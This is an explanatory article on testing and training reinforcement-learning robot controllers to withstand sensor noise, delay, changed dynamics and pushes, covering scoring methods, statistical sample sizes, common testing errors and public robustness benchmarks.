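# Robustness of reinforcement-learning controllers: testing and training for sensor errors, delay, changed dynamics and attack

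## How a learned controller works and where its loop can be disturbed

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the outcome, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Engineers use this method to build controllers for machines such as walking robots, vehicles and industrial plants. A neural network learns a rule, called the policy, that turns sensor readings into commands for the machine. Engineers train most policies for walking robots in a physics simulator, where falls cause no damage and thousands of copies of the robot can practise in parallel. The real machine always differs somewhat from the simulated one. Its sensors are noisy, its signals arrive late, its motors and weight don't match the model, and people bump into it. In some settings, an attacker may also falsify the sensor readings.

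A controller is robust to the extent that it keeps performing under such disturbances. The word comes from control engineering, where since the 1980s "robust control" has meant designing a controller to stay stable and maintain its performance despite a stated amount of error in the model of the machine. A neural-network policy usually has no such guarantee, so engineers find its limits mostly by testing.

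### One turn of the loop

One example of a learned controller is a walking policy for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained the policy in simulation and then ran it on the real robot without further training. In simulation, the control loop runs 50 times per simulated second, as follows.

Software assembles an observation of 48 numbers. Twelve give the trunk's velocity, its turning rate, the direction of gravity relative to it, and the velocity the user requested. The other 36 give the position and velocity of each of the twelve motorized joints and the policy's previous output. The real robot estimates its forward speed with a Kalman filter, a standard method for inferring a quantity from noisy measurements. Because this speed is estimated rather than measured directly, the observation can be wrong even when every sensor works.

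The policy, a network with three hidden layers, maps the 48 numbers to 12. Software multiplies these by 0.2 and adds them to the joint angles of a normal standing pose to get a target angle for each joint. A low-level motor controller then pulls each joint toward its target roughly as a damped spring would, with a torque that grows with the remaining gap and shrinks with the joint's speed. The simulator advances the physics in two-millisecond steps, ten for each policy decision, to compute the robot's next state. The sensors read that state, and the loop starts again.

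### States, returns and values

The mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r for each step, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A policy π gives the probability of each action. Because a robot sees only an observation of its state, the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the partially observable version of the model, which adds a function from states to observations.

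The Markov property is easily violated on hardware. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, trained a small quadruped, the Minitaur, to walk with about two hours of practice on the real machine. Because of delays and foot contacts, the latest reading was not enough to predict what would happen next, so the researchers also gave the policy the past five observations and actions.

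The return is the total reward collected in an episode. Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version, in which a factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further ahead. The value of a state is the discounted return that the policy can expect from there:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | start in s ] = E[ r₀ + γV(s′) ]

The right-hand form, the Bellman equation, shows that a disturbance leading to a worse next state s′ also lowers the value of the present state. The discount γ also sets how much later rewards count in training. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz used γ = 0.99. At fifty decisions a second, a reward one second away then counts for 61 percent of its full value, and a fall five seconds away counts for about 8 percent.

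Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one of two algorithms that train most of the policies discussed here. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between running the current policy to collect data and using that data to adjust the policy. It makes an action more likely if the result was better than a learned value function predicted, and less likely if the result was worse. Because large updates can ruin a working policy, a clipping rule removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 percent, in one update.

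Soft actor-critic (SAC), developed by Haarnoja and colleagues, stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. It trains two networks to estimate the value of each action in a given state, uses the lower estimate, and shifts the policy toward actions that score well. The score includes a bonus for entropy, the randomness in the choice of action.

PPO discards its data after each update. This matters little in a fast simulator, but it is a serious drawback on a real robot, where new data takes longer to collect. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) call PPO the de facto standard for legged robots and report that a modified SAC now matches it across seven simulated platforms.

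Neither algorithm, in its basic form, optimizes for conditions outside its training data. Haarnoja and colleagues, however, credit the entropy bonus with making their Minitaur robot's gait robust. The robot had practised only on flat ground, yet it walked up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. They did not run the robot with a policy trained without the bonus, so it remains a conjecture that the bonus made its gait robust.

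### Where a disturbance enters

The loop offers five places where something can go wrong.

| Point of entry | What changes | Example on the walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The numbers that reach the policy | Noise, a constant offset, a dead sensor, a falsified reading |
| Timing | When readings or commands arrive | The policy acts on a posture that is already 40 milliseconds old |
| Command | The order that reaches the motors | A miscalibrated joint, a motor at its limit |
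| Dynamics | How the body responds to the same command | A payload, a slippery floor |
| Outside force | A push that no command produced | A kick, a gust of wind |

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts disturbances in nearly this way, but it files outside forces under dynamics and adds errors in the reward and changes in the visible scene. The separate row for forces is useful in practice because a kick lasts an instant, while a slippery floor stays slippery. Reward errors differ from the other disturbances because, as Schott and colleagues point out, a policy needs its reward only during training.

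One physical fault can enter the control loop at two points. If the policy and the motor-level controller read the same joint encoder, a bad encoder distorts both the observation and the torque.

Training set-ups for real robots cover these points unevenly. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz added noise to the sensor readings, varied foot friction between 0.4 and 1.1, scaled the mass of the robot's links by 0.8 to 1.3, and simulated a push every 10 to 15 seconds by resetting the trunk's velocity to a random value of up to one metre per second. They do not list delay. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) included delayed actions and random motor gains, as well as pushes and variations in mass and friction.

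How a tester picks the disturbance matters as much as where it enters the loop. A tester draws a random disturbance from a probability distribution, for example by sampling a new friction coefficient for every episode. For a fixed disturbance, the tester sets friction to a value such as 0.4 and repeats the trial, which isolates the effect of that change. An opponent, usually an optimization program, chooses an adversarial disturbance. It uses the current state to compute the change that will hurt the policy most within a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed. Random errors tend to cancel over many steps, but an opponent can push in the harmful direction every time and save the largest push for when the robot stands on two feet. Disturbances of equal size can therefore have very unequal effects. Attacks on observations apply the same idea to the policy's inputs.

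### Why a closed loop differs from an image classifier

A controller's output helps to produce its next input. Much of the early work on attacking neural networks concerned image classifiers, which lack this feedback. The attacker of a classifier looks for the smallest change to a picture that flips its label, and a successful attack does not affect the next picture. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation at one step affects the rest of a controller's episode only if it changes the action, whereas a change in the dynamics directly alters the next state and with it everything afterwards. Even a changed action does not necessarily cause failure, because later actions may make up for it.

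A toy model shows what feedback can and cannot repair. Let x be the sideways lean of the robot's trunk, and suppose that each command u shifts the lean by its own amount, while a disturbance d may shift it further:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + dₜ, with the rule uₜ = −1.2 × (measured lean)

Suppose a single push creates a lean of 1. The rule overshoots slightly, so the lean goes to −0.2, then 0.04, and is soon negligible. If there is no push but the sensor reads too high by a constant amount b, the lean settles at −b. Feedback cannot remove this error, because at that lean the sensor reads zero, as if the robot were upright.

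Delay is worse in this case. If each command takes effect one step late, the same rule and the same push produce swings of 1, −1.4, 1.9 and −2.6, which keep growing. Without feedback, the two versions of the robot would look almost identical, with one responding a step after the other. *Reticulating Splines*, Benjamin Recht's notes for a graduate lecture on control, makes the general point that systems with nearly the same behaviour can perform completely differently once a controller closes the loop, and that engineers usually cannot tell in advance which parts of a model have to be right.

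Errors are harder to correct on a real robot than in the toy example. Gravity makes a lean grow by itself, and past some angle no available torque will bring the trunk back. Sabatini and colleagues note that a single misstep on rough terrain can be enough to cause a fall. The return drops abruptly when the robot falls. Seo and colleagues end a walking episode as soon as any part other than the feet touches the ground. Their episodes last at most 20 seconds, so a robot that earns reward at a steady rate and falls after four seconds misses four fifths of the reward it could have collected.

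Feedback also helps real robots recover from disturbances. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz kicked the trunk of their Go1 three times, harder each time, and the robot stumbled but never fell. The test was small, and they used the trunk's speed as a proxy for the force of the kicks, which they did not measure directly. They also ran the policy at 100 decisions a second, although it had trained at 50. They claim that it recovers better than the manufacturer's controller, but they report kick tests only for the learned policy.

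### Three objectives, two gaits

Whether a policy counts as good depends on the conditions over which somebody adds up its return. Write J(π, P) for the expected return of policy π when the machine follows dynamics P:

J(π, P) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T ]

Here T is the number of steps in the episode. With P₀ for the nominal dynamics, meaning those of the undisturbed training setting, D for a probability distribution over possible dynamics, and U for an uncertainty set, a designer can maximize any of these:

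- nominal return: J(π, P₀)
- average return: the mean of J(π, P) when P comes from D
- worst-case return: the minimum of J(π, P) over every P in U

Ordinary training maximizes the nominal return. Domain randomization draws new physical parameters for the simulator in each episode and maximizes the average return, while robust Markov decision processes maximize the minimum return. The formulas here vary the dynamics, but the same three objectives also apply to sensor errors, delays and pushes.

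Suppose a robot can learn one of two gaits, with these invented returns:

| Gait | Normal ground | Slippery ground | Equal average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Cautious | 80 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

Nominal training on normal ground selects the fast gait, which scores 100 there against 80 for the cautious gait. It doesn't include the other kind of ground, where the fast gait scores only 20. If both kinds of ground are equally common, the cautious gait has the higher average score, 75 to 60. It also has the better worst case, 70 to 20.

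Whether the average and the worst case favor the same gait depends on the weight given to slippery ground. Let p be the share of slippery ground. The fast gait then averages 100 − 80p and the cautious one 80 − 10p, so the fast gait has the higher average when p is below 2/7, or about 29 percent. A designer who averages therefore has to specify how often the floor will be slippery, which nobody knows for many deployments. *Reticulating Splines* asks what the right distribution of friction coefficients could even be.

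The worst-case rule doesn't require these frequencies, but it does require a decision about which conditions to include in the set, and the result can be just as sensitive to that decision. If the set also includes a sheet of ice on which the fast gait returns 6 and the cautious gait 5, the rule switches to the fast gait. This gains one point on ice but loses 50 on slippery ground. Schott and colleagues report that if the set grows large enough to include wildly unrealistic conditions, training can produce a useless policy that gives every action the same probability. Engineers have long complained that robust control produces overly conservative controllers, and the cause is often a set that is too wide. How meaningful a worst-case score is therefore depends on how well the choice of set is justified.

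### Robustness and adaptation

Both gaits in the table are fixed, and each earns a lower return than the other on one of the two surfaces. A controller that could detect which surface it was on would use the fast gait on normal ground and the cautious gait on slippery ground, for returns of 100 and 70 and an equally weighted average of 85. Its policy would be adaptive, meaning that it infers a change from its observations and adjusts its behaviour, whereas a robust policy withstands a change without needing to know that it has happened.

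A network with fixed weights can adapt if it receives a history of observations and actions, because the robot's recent responses to commands carry information about friction, load and delay. Schott and colleagues mention recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, as a way to detect changed dynamics. The alternative is to keep training on the robot itself, which is Sabatini and colleagues' long-term reason for wanting an algorithm that can reuse its data.

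The figure of 85 assumes that the controller recognizes the ground instantly. If the robot spends the first fifth of a slippery episode in the fast gait, and each gait earns its return evenly over time, the slippery return falls from 70 to 60. If the robot falls during that fifth, the episode ends before the adjustment can help. An adaptive controller therefore needs to be robust enough to survive until it recognizes the change. A test that holds friction constant throughout will not show how the controller copes when the floor changes while the robot is walking.

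## Choosing the disturbances, their sizes and the scores

A walking policy that falls when its signals arrive 60 milliseconds late may be adequate for a robot with a delay of 20 milliseconds but is useless for one with a delay of 76 milliseconds. The tester therefore starts by measuring the machine and uses those measurements to set the size of each disturbance. The tester then describes each disturbance precisely enough for others to repeat it, and decides before the first run which score will count and how many episodes are needed to measure it.

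### Measuring the machine

Sensors are the easiest part to check. The tester leaves the robot standing still in a known posture and records every reading for a few minutes. The gap between the average reading and the true value is the bias, and the scatter around the average is the noise. A second recording after a restart shows whether the bias stays the same. These figures are probably too low for a walking robot, because a robot standing still has no foot impacts or motor vibration.

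Readings computed from other readings need their own check. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) worked with the Mini Pupper 2, a four-legged robot that costs about $300 and whose motors report only their position. The position noise had a standard deviation of 0.101 radians. When they computed joint speed by subtracting successive positions, 25 times a second, the speed noise had a standard deviation of 3.17 radians per second. This is close to the roughly 3.6 expected if the errors in successive positions are independent (√2 × 0.101 × 25).

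They then added increasing noise to the joint readings in simulation and compared the gait with the one produced when those readings were all set to zero. Noisy readings worked better than zeros up to a standard deviation of about 0.2. On the real robot, position noise was below that threshold but speed noise was far above it, so they set the speed readings to zero. The threshold is only a rough guide for speed, because the simulation test added noise to positions, speeds and motor efforts together, and these have different units.

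A tester can measure latency by time-stamping a command and its effect. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, sent a one-time-step voltage pulse to a motor of their Minitaur robot and timed how long the movement took to appear in the readings. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the motor-level loop and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the policy, which ran on a separate computer. Weddington and colleagues instead commanded smooth oscillations at 1 to 10 cycles per second and found that a time shift of 76 milliseconds best aligned the commanded motion with the measured one. Their method takes longer, but it also showed that the joints followed commands poorly above 3 cycles per second, which a single pulse would not have revealed.

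The tester needs bounds on mass, friction and motor strength more than exact values. Tan and colleagues took a Minitaur robot apart and weighed its links, so they let mass vary by only 20 percent either way. They let inertia vary by 50 percent because it was hard to measure and they had estimated it from each part's shape. They varied battery voltage from 14.0 to 16.8 volts, to cover a low and a full charge, and foot friction from 0.5 to 1.25, the typical range for rubber feet on carpet. They chose these ranges for training, but the same reasoning gives ranges for a test; for example, a robot that will walk on wet tiles needs a different friction range.

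Motors deserve the most care. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) calls their behaviour a dominant source of modelling error. Where a data sheet isn't enough, engineers use system identification, which means recording the real machine's motion and adjusting the model's parameters until the simulated motion matches. This no longer requires a torque sensor. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) describes a motor model fitted to joint-position recordings alone. The model's average error on new motions was 7.54 milliradians, compared with 14.20 for a model trained on test-stand data.

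A sensitivity analysis shows which parameters are worth this effort, but the ranking depends on the controller. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two policies to balance a pendulum on a cart, one on a detailed model of the laboratory apparatus and one on a simplified model without friction. They then ranked twelve physical parameters by their influence on the system under each policy. Friction on the cart ranked ninth for the policy trained on the detailed model and fifth for the other. The policy trained on the simplified model balanced the pendulum in simulations of both models, but on the real cart it failed in three of five runs and never settled in the other two. A tester should therefore repeat the ranking after retraining, and should not treat success in simulation as evidence that the parameters were measured well enough.

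### Writing a disturbance down

A description such as "we added 5 percent noise" doesn't give enough detail to repeat a test. Chen and colleagues specify each disturbance with seven fields: source, quantity, mode, magnitude, a rule for when to draw a new value, an optional schedule and a random seed. The table lists these fields for three disturbances. The offset column uses the range that Tan and colleagues chose for orientation sensors. The other two columns follow tests by Chen and colleagues on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that takes a decision every 8 milliseconds.

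| Field | Sensor offset | Weakening motors | Pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Observation | Dynamics | Outside force |
| Quantity | Trunk pitch | Motor strength | Force on the torso |
| Mode | Random | Fixed | Random direction |
| Magnitude | Up to ±0.05 radians | From 100 down to 80 percent | 60 newtons for 12 steps |
| New draw | Every episode | None | Every push |
| Schedule | Constant | Steady decline over 1,000 steps | Every 250 steps |
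| Seed | 17 | None | 18 |

How often the simulator draws a new error can matter more than the error's magnitude. If it draws an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 at every step, the average error over 50 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.007. If it draws the error once and holds it, like the constant sensor error in the toy model, the average keeps the full standard deviation of 0.05.

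A specification should also give any delay in milliseconds and the point at which command noise enters, two details that are often left out. A delay of one step is 8 milliseconds on Hopper but 20 on the simulated Go1 quadruped. If noise enters before the software limit when the policy already commands maximum torque, the limit removes every upward error and only downward errors reach the motor.

The tested range should include the value measured on the hardware, along with milder and harsher levels. For a two-armed robot that fits a battery into a computer mouse, Chen and colleagues took a delay of 83 milliseconds and a command noise of 0.020 radians from hardware logs and used them as the second of four levels. The milder level shows whether the policy also works on slightly better hardware, and the two harsher ones show how much margin it has.

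### Sweeps, grids and combinations

Single-factor sweeps, which vary one quantity and leave the others at their nominal values, are good for diagnosis. Tan and colleagues tested ten values for each of ten parameters, which made 100 simulated environments. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran separate five-level sweeps of command noise, observation noise and muscle strength on a simulated human body with 416 muscles.

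Varying one disturbance at a time cannot show what happens when two occur together. Suppose a leg motor can deliver 100 units of torque and the gait needs 70. The robot still walks if a payload raises the need to 90, or if a low battery reduces the limit to 80. With both, the gait needs 90 units but the motor can deliver only 80. Each disturbance uses 20 units of the same 30-unit reserve, so the robot can tolerate either one but not both. Disturbances can also offset each other, as when a lighter body makes up for a weak motor. When Chen and colleagues applied disturbances jointly in two simulated tasks, the combination reduced performance more than any single disturbance did, and both policies they tested fell below half their nominal score.

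A grid tests every combination of the chosen values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion conditions. Varying only two of the ten parameters at a time, with three values each, makes 405 conditions across all the pairs, which is easy in simulation. A sensible plan is to run a full grid for the two or three quantities that draw on the same reserve, add random combinations of all the quantities, and include the bad conditions that the operator can already foresee, such as a full load on a wet floor with an old battery. Several public suites implement plans of this kind.

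### The scores

Raw returns are hard to compare across tasks because each task has its own reward scale. The normalized return puts them on a common one:

S = 100 (R − Rmin) / (Rmax − Rmin)

Here R is the average return, and Rmin and Rmax are fixed reference returns. For Hopper, Chen and colleagues set Rmin to −20.27, the return of random actions, and Rmax to 3234.3, the return of an expert policy. A return of 1,600 then scores 49.8. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 100. Anyone averaging scores across tasks needs to check the reference returns first, because a score of 100 matches the return of an expert policy in Hopper but the nominal return of an ordinary PPO policy in Pusher, an object-pushing task.

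Retention is the return under a disturbance divided by the nominal return. This ratio is misleading when returns are negative. In a reaching task that scores minus the distance to the goal, a policy whose return drops from −1 to −2 has a retention of 200 percent. If the returns are first normalized with Chen and colleagues' references for their reaching task, −8.42 and 0, the scores are 88 and 76 and the retention is 87 percent. Even a correct retention can mislead, because it favors policies with low nominal returns. A policy that drops from 50 to 45 retains 90 percent, while one that drops from 100 to 70 retains only 70 percent but is better in both conditions.

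Both scores describe one condition. To judge a whole grid, the tester has to combine many. Suppose a walking policy earns these invented normalized returns:

| Mass | Friction 0.4 | Friction 0.8 | Friction 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 90 | 95 | 95 |
| 100 percent | 84 | 100 | 97 |
| 120 percent | 9 | 92 | 94 |

The heavy robot nearly always falls on the slippery floor, but the mean score of 84 hides this. Two sweeps through the nominal cell in the middle, each varying one factor, would not test that combination, and their lowest score would be 84.

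Three other scores reveal the failure. The minimum is the lowest cell, here 9. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst fraction of outcomes. For the worst third of this grid it is (9 + 84 + 90) / 3 = 61. The failure rate is the share of cases that miss a stated requirement. If the requirement is a score of 50, one cell in nine fails, or 11 percent. Compare a more cautious policy that scores 80 in every cell:

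| Score | Policy in the grid | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 84 | 80 |
| CVaR, worst third | 61 | 80 |
| Minimum | 9 | 80 |
| Share of failing cells | 11 percent | 0 |

The first policy is better only by the mean, which weights all nine conditions as if they were equally common. Chen and colleagues' main scores are means over conditions, factors and tasks. Ou and colleagues plot the success rate against the size of the disturbance and report the area under the curve, which is also a kind of average. A policy that succeeds 62.5 percent of the time at every disturbance size has the same area as one whose success rates at five evenly spaced sizes are 100, 100, 80, 20 and 0 percent.

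The minimum has weaknesses too. It depends on a single cell, which may be the lowest only by chance when there are few episodes. If nine cells have the same true score and each estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the lowest estimate will be about 7 points too low on average. Rerunning the worst cell with new episodes corrects this. The minimum can also be too high, because the policy may do worse between the grid points than on them, just as a weak attack makes a policy look more robust than it is.

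CVaR is steadier, and the tester can also compute it over single episodes, which matters because a cell's average can hide falls. For example, nineteen episodes that score 100 and one that scores 0 average 95. For a machine that can hurt someone or break, the failure rate is usually the most useful number, provided the tester defines failure beforehand. Ou and colleagues count an episode as a success only if the simulated body completes the task, stays up and meets a safety condition.

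### How many seeds and episodes

Two kinds of chance affect a result. The training seed sets the random numbers used in learning, and two seeds can produce quite different policies from the same method. Test episodes then vary in their starting posture and disturbances. With k seeds and n episodes for each, the standard error of the average return is

√( σ²seed / k + σ²episode / (kn) )

where the two σ are the standard deviations between seeds and between episodes. Take 10 points for seeds and 20 for episodes. Five seeds with 20 episodes each give a standard error of 4.9. Ten times as many episodes reduce it only to 4.5. Spreading the original 100 episodes over 20 seeds brings it down to 3. Chen and colleagues use five seeds with 20 episodes for most tasks, and correctly compute their uncertainty intervals by resampling whole seeds. All this concerns claims about a training method. Someone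 who wants to deploy one finished policy needs many episodes of that policy, and the other seeds are irrelevant.

A clean record proves less than it seems to. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, for which *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the formula:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

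After 20 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 13.9 percent at 95 percent confidence, and after 50 it could be as high as 5.8 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 percent takes 299 episodes without a failure, or 473 if one of them fails. Testing all nine cells of the grid this way takes at least 2,691 episodes. A simulator can run them in parallel, but few people can run that many on hardware. Tan and colleagues' best group of controllers trotted successfully in all nine runs on the robot, which is compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent.

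Comparing two policies also takes more episodes than most people expect. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent), yet there is still an 11 percent probability that the second is better. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, puts the uncertainty of a success rate near 50 percent at about ±30 points for 10 episodes and ±10 for 100. It recommends at least 100 episodes to resolve differences below 10 points. That looks optimistic, because the difference combines the uncertainties of both policies, so with 100 episodes each it is uncertain by about ±14 points. Reaching ±10 takes nearly 200 episodes per policy, or fewer if both policies face the same starting conditions and random draws, which removes some of the noise.

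These formulas assume independent episodes. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) is a benchmark in which a robot does one factory job after another without a reset. According to the paper, each job inherits the state left by the last, so the whole run should count as one sample. Likewise, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on the number of objects, not the number of attempts. By that rule, 300 walks on three floors are a sample of three for any claim about floors.

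Graded scores can save hardware time. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case where establishing a difference took 80 trials using only success or failure, but 18 using a continuous score. This was done with a sequential test, which checks the evidence after each trial and stops when it is strong enough. The tester has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because stopping an ordinary test as soon as the result looks good makes false positives more likely.

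### Errors that invalidate a test

The most common error is tuning on the test disturbances. A designer tests a policy, changes a setting, tests again and keeps whatever scores best. After many rounds, the policy suits those disturbances, and its score no longer predicts how it will handle others. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) note in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings. Designers can avoid this error by tuning on one set of disturbances and keeping another, with different values, combinations and seeds, for a single final test.

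Overlap between training and testing is harder to avoid when training includes disturbances. Chen and colleagues trained a version of SAC with domain randomization on three simulated walkers, drawing gravity, body shape and motor strength from 90 to 110 percent of nominal. Their mildest test level sets these same quantities to 90 and 110 percent, so only the randomized version has already trained under the test conditions. Only the harsher levels, which extend to 60 and 140 percent, test both versions outside their training conditions. They handle this better in their tests of a humanoid robot, where they sort the conditions into those inside the training range, on its edge and beyond it.

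Unequal training budgets can also make the wrong method look best. In the same benchmark, ATLA, which trains a policy against an opponent that falsifies its observations, had about 5 million training steps, while the plain PPO policy it builds on had 2 million. Chen and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the original ATLA work used the same pairing, but that doesn't show how much of any gain came from the extra training. A PPO run of 5 million steps would settle this. Budgets can also be compared by training time, and the time per step varies between methods. On one task, 2 million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours, while 1 million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. The number of settings a designer tried for each method is also part of its budget.

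Reporting only the best seed inflates a result. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, the best of five will be about 12 points above the mean on average. Reporting the score from the best point in training has a similar effect, especially if only one method is scored that way.

Selecting controllers is legitimate when the data used to choose them is separate from the data used to judge them. Tan and colleagues trained 100 controllers for each experiment, picked the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each three times on the robot. The robot runs were a fair test of those three controllers, but they give little idea of how the other 97 would have walked.

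## Public benchmarks and what they have found

A public benchmark suite fixes the tasks, disturbances and scores in advance, so laboratories can compare their results, which they cannot do when each designs its own robustness test. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have often evaluated robust methods in one-off environments, which can be narrow or fitted too closely to the method being tested.

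The Real-World RL Suite, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues released in 2020, was an early attempt at a better benchmark. According to Chen and colleagues, it includes tests of delay and of several disturbances at once, but no robust training methods. It is the only one of the six earlier libraries and benchmarks they compare with their own that tests delay.

Four newer suites are available. RRLS, by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), looks for the worst case over a grid of physical parameters. Robust-Gymnasium covers many more tasks and kinds of disturbance. RobustRLlib, by Chen and colleagues, adds delay and a library of training methods. MSK-Bench, by Ou and colleagues, covers simulated bodies moved by muscles.

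| Suite | Disturbances | Tasks | Main score | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRLS | Mass, friction, outside forces | 6 simulated bodies | Lowest and average return over a grid | How bad can things get if the machine or floor differs from the model? |
| Robust-Gymnasium | Observations, rewards, commands, dynamics, scene | Over 60, in eleven sets | Return, mostly with the disturbance present in training | Can an algorithm still learn under this disturbance? |
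| RobustRLlib | The same, plus timing | 14, from a hopping robot to a humanoid | Average normalized return | Which existing method is a good starting point? |
| MSK-Bench | Muscle commands, observations, muscle force | 22, on a body with 416 muscles | Area under the success curve | Does a muscle-driven body tolerate noise and changes in strength? |

RRLS changes up to three physical parameters at a time. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, these are floor friction, torso mass and thigh mass. The software divides each range into evenly spaced values, and the tester runs the policy with every combination. The ranges are so wide that one leg of Ant, a four-legged robot, can have up to 75 times its normal mass. Hopper's normal torso mass is 3.53, but the tested range stops at 3.0, so the grid does not include the undisturbed robot.

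A user of Robust-Gymnasium chooses a task, a disturbance and the steps at which it acts. The user can apply the disturbance only in testing, or in training as well. If it is applied only in testing, the result shows how well a finished policy performs under a disturbance that was not added in training. If it is also applied in training, a low return may mean that the algorithm learned badly from noisy data, and not that the finished policy is fragile. Most of Gu and colleagues' experiments include the disturbance in training. Chen and colleagues normally train each policy on the undisturbed task, unless the method includes its own disturbances, and then freeze the policy before testing it.

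### Changed bodies and surfaces

Zouitine and colleagues compared five training methods on five tasks, varying three parameters in each task. One method, TD3, is an ordinary algorithm similar to SAC, with no mechanism for robustness. The other four build on TD3: domain randomization; RARL, in which an opponent pushes the robot during training; NR-MDP, in which an opponent tampers with the commands; and M2TD3, in which an opponent picks the physical parameters. The researchers trained each policy for five million steps, with ten seeds per method, and ran five test episodes per seed in every cell of the grid.

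They report the results on a scale where TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1:

score = (v − v_TD3) / |v_M2TD3 − v_TD3|

Here v is either the lowest return over the grid or the average return. The scores below are means over the five tasks.

| Method | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 | 0 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

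M2TD3 has the highest worst-case return and domain randomization has the highest average, which is what each method optimizes. Domain randomization achieves about half of M2TD3's worst-case gain without training against an opponent. RARL raises the worst-case return but has a lower average than plain TD3, so someone who expects mostly moderate conditions would do better with plain TD3. NR-MDP does worse than TD3 on both scores, perhaps because it trained against disturbed commands while the test varies mass and friction.

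These scores are less reliable than they look because the scale's unit is the gap between TD3 and M2TD3. Where that gap is small, ordinary variation between seeds can produce a large score. Suppose TD3's lowest return is 400. A method that reaches 500 scores 0.5 if M2TD3 reaches 600, but 10 if M2TD3 reaches only 410. On the task in which a humanoid stands up from the floor, M2TD3's worst-case score is 1 with a spread of 3.32, and ten seeds are not enough to show that it beats TD3. M2TD3's lead over domain randomization is clearest on Ant, at 1.00 against 0.06. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, domain randomization is slightly ahead.

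Readers should also rely on the paper's table over its text when comparing the worst-case performance of domain randomization and RARL. According to the text, domain randomization does better except on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, but in the table it does better only on those three tasks.

Chen and colleagues compare far more methods. Their library has 17 robust and 6 standard algorithms, although the 17 are 13 methods, four of them in two versions. Eight of the 17 learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data rather than by practising on the machine. The tests cover 273 disturbance configurations: 220 that mostly vary one physical quantity at a time, 44 that test each kind of disturbance separately on Hopper, and 9 that include combinations. In most of them, the 20 test episodes for each of the five training seeds are paired, so every policy is tested with the same evaluation seed.

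There are somewhat fewer than 273 distinct settings because some are counted twice. Chen and colleagues ran online and offline methods on the same three walking and running robots, so 72 settings appear twice among the 220. The 44 also consist of 22 settings, each used twice.

The main comparison is between 14 robust algorithms and the 6 standard ones under the 220 configurations, which fall into four levels of severity. For the three walkers and runners, the levels range from 10 to 40 percent from nominal. The robust group leads the standard group by 10.3 points of normalized return at the mildest level and by 5.1 points at the strongest. Both groups' scores decline as the disturbances grow.

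These figures apply to a changed machine or environment. Of the 220 settings, eight tamper with commands in two maze tasks and the rest change the physics. None adds sensor noise or delay. The severity levels also differ between tasks. The largest cut in Hopper's motor strength is 40 percent, while the smallest cut for a simulated arm that reaches for a target is 60 percent.

Part of the lead comes from the base algorithms that most robust methods modify, since some of these algorithms are better than others. Chen and colleagues therefore report two gains for each family of methods. The first is each method's gain over its own base, where a matching base exists. The second is the whole family's gain over the average of all six standard algorithms.

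| Family | Methods with a matching base | Gain over own base (95 percent interval) | Gain over all standard algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 3 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 2 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | 1 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | 1 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures | 3 | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

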